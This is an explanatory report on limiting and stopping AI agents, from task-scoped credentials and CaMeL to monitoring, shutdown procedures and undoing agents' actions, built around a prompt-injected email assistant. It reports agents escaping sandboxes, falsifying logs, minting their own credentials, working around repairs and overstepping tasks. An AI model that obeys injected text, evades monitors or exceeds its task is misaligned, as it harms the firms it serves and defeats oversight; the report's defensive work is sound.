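OpenAI recommends granting access task by task. The manager's request creates a task token that records who asked, which running agent will do the work, and what the work is for. The software around the model exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each of which works for a short time, on one resource, and for one kind of action. A credential manager can keep these credentials out of the text the model reads, so the model can't repeat them to an outsider. The mail server or file store then checks each request itself.

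For the price list, the assistant might get credentials that last 15 minutes and only let it read this supplier's messages, edit one spreadsheet and send mail. If the hostile message hijacks the assistant, it can't use those credentials to open the contracts or delete mail. But it can still send out the spreadsheet, which contains the other suppliers' prices.

Short-lived credentials are also less useful to a thief. If a firm's assistants carry out 200 tasks in an eight-hour day and credentials last 15 minutes, only about six tasks have valid credentials at any moment. The attackers in the Drift theft, by contrast, used stolen tokens for ten days. But a thief who takes over the service that issues credentials can create new ones, so that service needs more protection than any single agent.

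Even narrow permissions can allow an agent to do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which was not part of the task. A spending limit would cap the cost, but preventing the renewal would require a separate approval step for new commitments.

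### An account of its own

As long as the assistant logs in as the manager, the mail server treats them as the same user. If the assistant has its own account instead, it can't write to colleagues in the manager's name, and the firm can cancel its access without locking the manager out.

Otherwise, a separate account does little to limit what a compromised agent can reach. It mainly helps with record-keeping. OpenAI recommends logs that connect the person who made a request with the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. After an incident, the firm's staff can then tell whether the manager or the assistant made each of the day's changes.

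### Sandboxes and single-use machines

*AgentSpy* (2026) reports that current coding agents come with a sandbox. By default, the agent can write inside its project folder, but the sandbox restricts network access and writing elsewhere. Moving the email assistant from the laptop into a sandbox would keep it from reaching the manager's saved passwords and local files.

A single-use machine also limits how long a compromise can last. The firm creates a fresh virtual computer for each task and deletes it afterwards, along with any program a hijacked agent left on it. Starting each machine takes some time, and the assistant loses its memory, such as the note that this supplier quotes in euros. The firm can save such notes elsewhere, but hostile text may survive in them. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) warn in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that any storage an agent writes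 to and later reads can carry a compromise from one task to another.

Sandboxes don't stop an agent from misusing functions it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Sandboxing is therefore less effective for an office assistant that needs to send email than for an agent that only runs calculations.

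### Allowlists and gateways

An allowlist specifies the only destinations the agent is permitted to contact. The firm enforces it at a gateway, a server that all the agent's traffic must pass through and that records each request. For the price task, the gateway could allow email only to the supplier's address on file and block all web requests, including image requests, which can carry data out.

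With the allowlist in place, the assistant can no longer send anything to an unknown address or spread the message to the manager's contacts. But in this example the attackers are reading the supplier's mailbox, so the assistant can still send them the other suppliers' prices. The allowlist doesn't restrict which data goes to an approved address.

Fixed lists of allowed sites don't suit agents such as research assistants, which have to visit sites that nobody could have listed in advance. For a travel assistant, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing only web addresses from trusted sources and refusing any that the agent constructs, which could contain private data. Coding agents often need to download packages, so their lists have to grow for those tasks. Each addition makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker another possible way to get data out.

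### Which powers to combine

Meta's rule helps developers decide which of these limits an agent most needs. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (for example by editing a record) or communicate externally

Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things within one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change the state of a system or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

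Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. It added "change state" to the third property so that the rule covers damage such as a deleted database as well as data theft. Willison welcomed the rule as the best practical advice then available.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that could be restricted in any one of three ways. It could process mail only from trustworthy senders. It could have no access to sensitive data or systems, so a hijacking would have no meaningful impact. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

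In the manager's case, most of these options fail. The rule depends on knowing whom to trust, but the supplier is both a trusted sender and a trusted recipient, and attackers control its account. An assistant without access to private data couldn't do the job. The remaining option is a check by a person, which works only if the manager reads the draft carefully.

Meta's rule allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Even under the rule, an agent that processes untrusted input and can communicate externally, but has no access to private data, can send spam if an attacker hijacks it. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or protect against an agent's own mistakes.

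### Separating agents from one another

Developers might try to satisfy the Rule of Two by dividing the work among several agents. One agent reads the supplier's mail, another edits the spreadsheet and a third sends replies, so none of them has all three properties. This is a form of segmentation, which limits the tools and other agents that each agent can reach.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) presents a strict version built for a team that pays a firm's suppliers. The system runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices) with only about 10,000 lines of code. Computer-checked mathematical proofs show that programs running on seL4 can affect each other only through permitted channels.

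In the design by Alhindi's team, each agent and each tool runs as an isolated program. The agent that reads suppliers' email has a channel to the inbox but none to the bank, so it can't pay anyone even if an email tells it to. One agent can approve payments and a different agent can make them, so neither can complete a payment alone. The kernel attaches a number to every call that identifies the caller. The caller can't change this number, so a hijacked agent can't impersonate another.

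On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office-style tasks with planted attacks, these limits cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The kernel still blocked 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled the agent's own code. Its limits don't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. However, Alhindi's agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the 48% starting figure is probably much higher than it would be with a current model.

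But text can still travel along the permitted links. The agent that reads the mail may include hostile instructions in its answer to an agent with more access, and the kernel does not block permitted messages. A group of agents can therefore have all three of Meta's properties even though each agent has only two. Alhindi's software checks for such combinations before the system starts, using the same specification that the kernel enforces. This works because the links are fixed in advance, which suits an accounts office but not a general assistant that adds tools while running.

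### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, prevents hostile text from changing an agent's plan, even when a model obeys that text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one language model has the tools and another reads the untrusted material.

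For the price list, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the manager's request but not the supplier's message. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the prices, puts them in the spreadsheet and sends an acceptance.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs the prices, the interpreter gives the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a set format, such as a list of numbers.
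4. The interpreter stores the answer under a name. The program can use that name without the privileged model ever reading the contents.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks where the data came from, who may see it and whether a policy permits this use.

The hidden instructions reach only the quarantined model. The program contains no step for forwarding contracts, and the quarantined model can't add one.

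A fixed program isn't enough, because the quarantined model's answers can still be wrong. If the program takes the reply address from the message instead of from the firm's records, the attackers could supply their own address, and the program would send the acceptance there. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw in Willison's earlier proposal.

Their remedy was to attach labels, called capabilities, to every piece of data. An address from an untrusted message is labeled as untrusted, and so is anything the program derives from it. A policy might let the program send mail to trusted addresses but require it to ask the manager before sending to any other. Another policy could restrict the spreadsheet's contents to the purchasing staff, which would finally prevent the assistant from sending the other suppliers' prices to the hijacked account.

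The attackers can still lie about their own prices. CaMeL would put the false numbers in the right column and send the acceptance to the right address. Hayum and colleagues note that summaries have the same weakness, because a distorted summary may not break any rule that software can check.

### What CaMeL costs

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller quote an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL. Later tests by other researchers confirm that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks, but they disagree widely about how much it reduces task completion.

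| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), adapted version on AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed, against 59 for the rival system SecureClaw |
| *CapLite* (2026), 15 models | 20 of 13,935 | 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 undefended |
| Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, teams of agents, 5 models | 0.2%, against 12.9% undefended | Completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average in a separate test of ordinary work |

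The results differ partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns so that the model could write a program to handle it. The choice of model also matters. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's failures on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and found that the program usually retrieved the information but stopped before doing what the user had asked.

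CaMeL prevents fewer tasks from being completed when the model is better, but it also has fewer successful attacks to prevent. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 percentage points. Without it, planted attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5 in 949 attempts. At these rates, a firm would lose about 13 tasks in every 100 to stop attacks that rarely work. The comparison understates CaMeL's benefit, because the attacks were fixed and attackers who adapt do much better. CaMeL's guarantee against changes to the plan also holds for attacks the researchers didn't think of. Losing those tasks might be worthwhile for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that sorts newsletters.

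According to *Twin Agent* (2026), designs that require a plan written in advance are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to look at results and change its approach. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers who accept this limitation and write that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

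### Successors to CaMeL

Several projects from 2026 try to make the approach more efficient or flexible. CapLite stopped every attack in its own tests and used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent. *Trident* (2026) lets the agent revise its plan after it learns something new. Of its three models, one plans but never reads untrusted text, another reads that text but has no permissions, and the third writes the security policies from trusted inputs alone. That model could spare users from writing policies by hand, which the CaMeL paper lists as a burden.

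*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, *CaMeLoT* searches every path through the plan for one that lacks the approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, after the agent had already changed other things.

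*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover anything that might appear there. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The agent retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, and misleading content on the screen could still steer it into a branch that suited the attacker.

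Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent in a team separately doesn't protect the team. When one agent delegates work to another, it may include text from an untrusted document in its request, and the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this can happen in any team protected this way that has a tool that returns untrusted data. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, and it added little overhead compared with ordinary CaMeL.

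All of these results come from benchmarks rather than daily use in a company. AI Sequrity Company employs some of the researchers behind the screen-based and team versions, which suggests commercial interest. Products already include the simpler controls, such as the sandboxes in coding agents and the limits on outbound requests in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Meta presents its examples of the Rule of Two as hypothetical.

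### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Rules can't be used to check whether the supplier's new prices are genuine, but a person can ring the supplier and ask. Most designs therefore require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying, deleting, signing or sending data outside the firm. The mail or payment system should hold the action until somebody approves it, because a hijacked model could skip the step if requesting approval were left to the model.

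OpenAI notes that approval before sending can't undo an assistant's earlier access to sensitive data or block a leak through another permitted route, so the assistant still needs limits on what it can open.

People are also unreliable at reviewing agents' actions. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and two such testers judging independently would both approve it about 75% of the time. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email when tired and jet-lagged. Approval requests can also leave out most of what an agent does. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, and they call this "an illusion of oversight".

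Asking for approval less often should help. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks for CaMeL. Reading open data needs only a basic check of its origin, changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and payments or outgoing mail need full checks and stronger approval. The assistant could then look up and file prices all day while the manager approved only a few messages.

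Delaying an agent's actions can hold up later steps that depend on them. *Kairos* (2026) tests a system that holds back an agent's effects on the outside world while the agent continues to work. Attackers who adapted to the system succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. On open-ended tasks without an attack, the agent completed 51.7% with the defence and 53.3% without it. Under attack, the defence lowered completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, mainly because later steps needed effects that the system was still holding.

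### The email assistant after each control

The table adds the controls one at a time. Each row assumes that the controls above it are in place and work correctly.

| Control added | What the hijacked assistant can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Read all mail, shared files and saved passwords, send them to anyone, delete or overwrite them |
| Credentials for one task | Open other mail and shared files, delete mail | Send out the price spreadsheet and the laptop's saved passwords, overwrite the spreadsheet |
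| Its own account | Write in the manager's name | The same, under its own name |
| Sandbox on a single-use machine | Reach the laptop, leave programs behind | Send the spreadsheet to anyone |
| Allowlist at a gateway | Write to strangers or the address book, make web requests | Send the spreadsheet to the supplier's hijacked account |
| Separate agents for reading, editing and sending | Open the spreadsheet from the agent that reads the message | Pass hostile text to an agent with more access |
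| CaMeL with data-flow policies | Add steps to the plan, send other suppliers' prices outside the firm | Enter false prices and accept them |
| Approval before the acceptance goes out | Accept false prices that the manager notices | Accept false prices that the manager misses |

The measures in the early rows remove most of the harm and interfere little with this task. Those in the later rows address the much smaller harm that remains, but they need more expensive software or more of the manager's attention. A firm with a limited budget would benefit from starting with the early measures, especially since narrower access also limits accidents.

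### Releasing updates in stages

Limits on one assistant give less protection when a bad update changes every copy at once. In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small share of users, waits, and checks for trouble before sending it to more. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in under an hour and a half, but the update still crashed 8.5 million devices. If the company had sent it to 1% of those devices first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed.

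For an agent, the update may be a new model, new standing instructions or a new tool. The firm can also stage these changes itself, but only for parts whose version it controls. For example, it could try a new version of the email assistant on ten mailboxes before rolling it out to a thousand.

A small first stage catches common faults but misses rare ones. If an update caused one mailbox in 500 to lose mail, a trial on ten mailboxes would have about a 2% chance of including an affected one. Malicious code that stays inactive until a certain date could pass every stage. Staging also delays urgent fixes, and the NCSC wants firms to install security updates within hours. When attackers are already using a flaw, a supplier may reasonably send the fix to everyone at once and accept the risk of a faulty update.

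### When the boundary itself fails

Each control adds software that can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through the package server that was supposed to be their only outside connection. A gateway connects to both sides of the boundary, so a firm has to protect and update it as part of that boundary. The firm has to do the same for any wiki or ticket system that agents share, because the agents can use it to pass messages.

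A firm can also misconfigure a sound control. Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before each run would reveal this kind of mistake. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the US agencies advise testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The agencies also advise against using only AI to restrain the models under test, and want developers to assess the surrounding software, the host computer and the network as well as the model.

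Detailed rules are easier to get wrong. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of connected services may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. Even Alhindi's team of five agents and five tools became 22 isolated programs with 43 channels between them, and the list of their permissions is 60,207 lines long. Software can check such a list, but a person is unlikely to read it. The proofs behind seL4 apply only to certain configurations, assume that the hardware works correctly, and don't cover leaks through timing.

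A firm's controls also cover only its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation's controls apply. If the packaging supplier also uses an assistant and attackers hijack it, the purchasing firm can refuse the assistant's messages but can't narrow its access, cancel its credentials or inspect its logs.

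## Detecting an incident and stopping it in time

Even a well-contained agent keeps acting within its limits until somebody stops it. If the purchasing assistant is entering false prices, the damage depends on how many it enters before the firm notices, decides what to do and cuts off its access.

### Why harmful actions look like normal work

An agent that goes wrong may show none of the signs of an intruder that security teams usually look for, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program nobody recognises. It uses a valid token on its usual machine and calls the tools its owner gave it. When a hijacked assistant emails a company's price spreadsheet to a supplier, the mail server records the same kind of event as when the assistant emails an order. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand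 where an AI system's "normal" behaviour could mask a compromise.

Normal behaviour is hard to define for an agent. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, but an assistant might open ten files on Monday and 400 on Tuesday because the manager asked for something different. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about the AI tools that attackers use, recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Those signs would help catch an agent copying a whole mailbox. But a busy agent produces bursts all day, and a hijacked one can do serious harm by sending a single email.

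Comparing each action with the task is more useful. The assistant may often have good reason to open contracts, but not while it is copying prices. Monitoring software can make this comparison only if it has access to the manager's request, which a mail server's log doesn't include.

A few actions are suspicious whatever the task, such as trying to use a false password that a firm has left where an agent might find it. No task needs that password, so an attempt to use it suggests that an intruder or an agent is looking for access it shouldn't have.

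### What to record

To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators need a record of:

- the instructions it received, including the user's request, the firm's standing instructions and messages from other agents
- the data it read, and where each item came from
- the tools it called, with the details of each request and its result
- the identity it used, meaning which account or token, and on whose behalf

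Suppose the firm learns that its price spreadsheet has reached the supplier. The tool record shows when it was sent, and the identity record shows that the assistant sent it, not the manager. The instructions show that the manager had asked only for an acceptance. Staff can then use the record of what the assistant read to find the message with the hidden text and search for it in other mailboxes. Without that record, they might mistake the hijacking for an error by the assistant and leave the same message in other mailboxes, where other assistants could read it.

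The agent must not be able to edit these records, since some of OpenAI's test agents falsified theirs. CISA recommends sending logs to a separate central system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. In its readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering.

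Thorough logs contain copies of what the agents read, so a thief who got into them would find much of the firm's private mail in one place. The firm has to restrict who can open the logs and decide how long to keep them.

### From an alert to a decision

People can't read all these records. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is so much data to go through.

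Automatic monitoring can still produce more alerts than people can handle. Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor flags nine of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours. Catching the tenth harmful action would leave this workload almost unchanged, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce it to about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real.

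Someone also has to act on a real alert. OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do so in June, when they advised that the test could continue.

Responders may have to act before they know the cause. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members, divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system, which include prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST planned separate guidance for each. For the first few minutes, though, a hijacked assistant opening a firm's contracts folder may look exactly like one that opened it by mistake. The firm can stop the assistant in either case and work out the cause afterwards.

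### How to stop an agent

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw. The stop has to come from outside the model. For the purchasing assistant, it would involve five steps:

1. Pause the task. The scaffolding stops carrying out the model's tool requests but keeps the text the model was working on.
2. Revoke the credentials. Revocation means cancelling an agent's credentials so that it can no longer act. The mail server and file store then refuse the token, even from a thief who has copied it.
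3. Cut network access. This isolates any program the agent has already started, and it also stops an agent that is using a password the firm doesn't know it has.
4. Stop related agents, such as those that share the assistant's credentials or memory, received its messages, or run the same faulty update.
5. Preserve the evidence, including the logs and copies of the machine's disk and memory.

The second step can take longer than it sounds. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has cancelled it. A stolen token then keeps working until it expires, which is another reason to use credentials that last 15 minutes. The agent may also have created its own credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. Staff can't cancel access they don't know about, so Saul recommends cataloguing every account, key and delegated permission an AI system uses.

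It is also hard to decide how many related agents to stop, because operators need to stop enough of them to end the incident without interrupting the work of unaffected agents. A log of messages between agents helps narrow the choice.

Using a fresh machine for each task makes evidence harder to preserve, because deleting the old machine also deletes whatever the attacker left on it. The software should keep any machine that has an open alert. CISA wants teams to practise collecting disk images and memory captures so they can do it quickly. But if the agent is still causing damage and collecting evidence would delay revoking its access, revocation should usually come first.

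### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent starts making wrong changes to customer records at its usual speed of 600 changes an hour. Staff notice after 90 minutes, take 30 minutes to decide to shut it down, and need another 10 to revoke its access. The number of wrong changes is the hourly rate multiplied by the total delay in hours:

600 × (90 + 30 + 10)/60 = 1,300.

The table shows how faster responses would change this.

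| Firm's response | Minutes to notice | Minutes to decide | Minutes to revoke | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 30 | 10 | 1,300 |
| Managers authorise the shutdown in advance | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Staff notice twice as fast | 45 | 30 | 10 | 850 |
| Both improvements | 45 | 0 | 10 | 550 |

Authorising the shutdown in advance prevents 300 of the original 1,300 wrong changes, but 900 happen before anyone notices the incident. Detection takes longer than the decision to shut down, so halving detection time helps more than eliminating the wait for a decision.

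The result is much worse if nobody is on duty. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the agent makes 4,900 wrong changes. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens says that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight.

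Damage also doesn't always build up evenly. The thieves at Binance took a large sum in the first four minutes, and an assistant can leak a spreadsheet in one second. A fast response can do little about such losses, so the firm has to prevent them by limiting what the agent may send or pay.

### Deciding in advance who may act

In its 30 November alert, CISA tells organisations to name people authorised to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to rehearse their plans for cases such as stolen identities and exposed credentials. CISA was writing about attackers' tools, but a firm needs to remove the same delay in containment when an incident involves its own agents.

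Testing matters as much as approval. At Binance, where transfers continued for nearly four hours, a rehearsal might have shown that staff had no quick way to cancel the permission the thieves were using.

The FBI began promoting a similar approach on 1 December under the name Countershift. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the 90-day campaign urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services.

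### The harm a shutdown can do

A firm can't authorise the most drastic response to every alert, because other people may depend on what the agent does. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, described to Zurier someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Saul suggests preparing a decision tree beforehand that shows what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems, and the consequences of doing nothing.

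Whether to pause the agent at once depends on how likely the alert is to be real. In the example above, half an hour of deliberation lets through up to 300 more wrong changes. Suppose each costs $100 to repair, or $30,000 in all, while pausing the agent for that half hour costs $3,000 in delayed work. Pausing at once is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 10% chance of being real. With the noisy monitor described earlier, fewer than 1% of alerts were real, so pausing at every alert would cost more than it saved. Immediate pauses are easier to justify when the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

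Where pausing an agent would be very disruptive, the firm needs options short of a full shutdown. For example, an agent that runs a water plant could keep reading the sensors but need an operator's approval for any change to the pumps. Operators must still know how to run the pumps by hand. If they have lost that skill, they may hesitate to switch the agent off even when they should.

Stopping an agent partway through a job can also leave data in an inconsistent state. An agent moving customer records between two systems may have deleted some from the first without yet saving them in the second. The scaffolding can avoid this by pausing the agent only between complete steps, though this makes the stop slightly slower.

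### Circuit breakers and escalation

An automatic stop takes effect without anyone having to deliberate during the emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes automatic stops, or circuit breakers, from escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe measures. The paper covers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

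Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as many agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connection between the agents should stop the competition. These circuit breakers are modeled on automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors, which are designed to act without deliberation and reset quickly. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead when an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Because such an adversary adapts, responders have to keep their measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

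| Severity class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automated kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
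| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of their infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent an existential outcome |

A single company can take only the measures in the first row on its own. Even among these, a quick reset works better against a faulty update than against a hijacking, because an attacker can try again as soon as the agent restarts. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale in July, when its agents set up a new message board the day after the company restarted its hacking tests.

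That incident also shows how hard it is to tell the two categories apart. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to undermine human control, yet they worked around OpenAI's repairs much as an adversary would. A company that classifies an incident before responding may lose the time a circuit breaker was supposed to save. It would do better to pause the agent first and treat it as a possible adversary until more is known.

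Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, which caused the larger delay in the worked example. A circuit breaker with a poorly chosen trigger may never trip. A limit of 1,000 changes an hour, for instance, wouldn't stop the agent in that example, which makes 600 wrong changes an hour. If the software paused the agent after every 200 changes until somebody had checked a sample, the firm could catch the fault after 200 changes instead of 1,300. This would require about three checks an hour.

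The paper also argues that preparing for the damage from a shutdown makes officials more likely to order one when necessary. Gruetzemacher discusses food supplies and power grids, but the same reasoning applies to the water plant whose operators can still run the pumps during a shutdown.

### The ten practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that cover the whole course of an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents but may also apply to deployers, so the last column below gives an example of what each stage could mean for the firm with the purchasing assistant.

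| Stage | Practices | Example for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Limit the assistant to one task's mail and files, and rehearse shutting it down |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Flag the opening of contracts during a price task, and test whether the alert works |
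| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Keep the hostile message and the logs, and revoke the assistant's token |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Confirm that the message can't hijack the assistant again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell the suppliers whose prices leaked, and the authorities |

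Much of the work on detection and response takes place during preparation. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, and software that enforces it automatically. They want organisations to be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly after an incident or a near-miss. They also recommend severity scores, drills, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

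The fourth practice deals with monitors that fail or that an agent interferes with. The agencies' advice not to rely on AI alone also applies here, because a second model can read far more than a person but may miss the same things as the first model.

According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Requiring an executive to approve every emergency stop could bring back the 30-minute delay. Executives can avoid this by approving the shutdown policy in advance and letting on-call staff or software carry it out, while keeping the decision to restart for themselves.

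People outside the organisation may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July, but they can't switch off somebody else's agent. The agencies therefore recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report problems. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the recommended practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, since the practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at the organisation running the agent. A company that might be affected can still prepare by using SANS's checklist to check whether its plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what it would owe its own customers.

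### Whether real teams are fast enough

Most public evidence on how quickly incidents are detected and stopped comes from individual cases, and it isn't encouraging. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out about two days after the attack began. OpenAI stopped the test more than nine weeks after the first agent's note. In the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the stolen tokens twelve days after attackers started using them. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, neither had noticed the intrusion.

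These cases probably make response times look longer than they are, because a company that stops an agent within a minute rarely makes the news. But undetected incidents are missing too. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer.

Government figures don't show how quickly incidents are stopped. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving attackers' AI tools, but a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Even that number would not show how long each response took.

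Practitioners offer opinions instead of measurements. Roy Katmor, who runs Orchid Security, told Zurier that attackers have the advantage if they operate at machine speed while defenders manage access at human speed. His company sells security products, so it benefits from the warning. Saul thinks teams that respond well "aren't faster" but prepared earlier. That fits the worked example, where advance authorisation saves half an hour without anyone working faster.

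A company can measure how fast it responds by introducing a harmless fault without warning the on-call staff, then timing how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and revoke access. SANS also asks whether companies have rehearsed for two or more serious incidents in the same week, but it means a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response. This can expose confusion about who is in charge, but it can't measure how long revoking access takes.

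## Repairing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. Staff can quickly restore an overwritten spreadsheet if an earlier version exists, but they can't recall a price list that has reached a competitor. How much a firm can repair depends on what the agent did and on what the firm saved beforehand.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

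An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if nobody can restore that state but a further action can make up for it, such as refunding a payment or correcting a message. Actions that leak contracts, destroy backups or injure people are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) expands these categories into five classes for labelling the tools an agent uses. The examples in the table apply those classes to the purchasing assistant.

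| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a price list |
| Restorable | The firm can put back the exact earlier state | Overwriting a cell in a spreadsheet that keeps its history |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ordering boxes that the supplier will take back for a fixed fee |
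| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking colleagues out of a shared account |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending one supplier's prices to another |

The firm can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't fully reverse its publication, because its readers still know what it said.

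The same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool made each change permanent before it returned a result, so the database's rollback command could not undo the change. The researchers could restore the old value only when they had saved it first.

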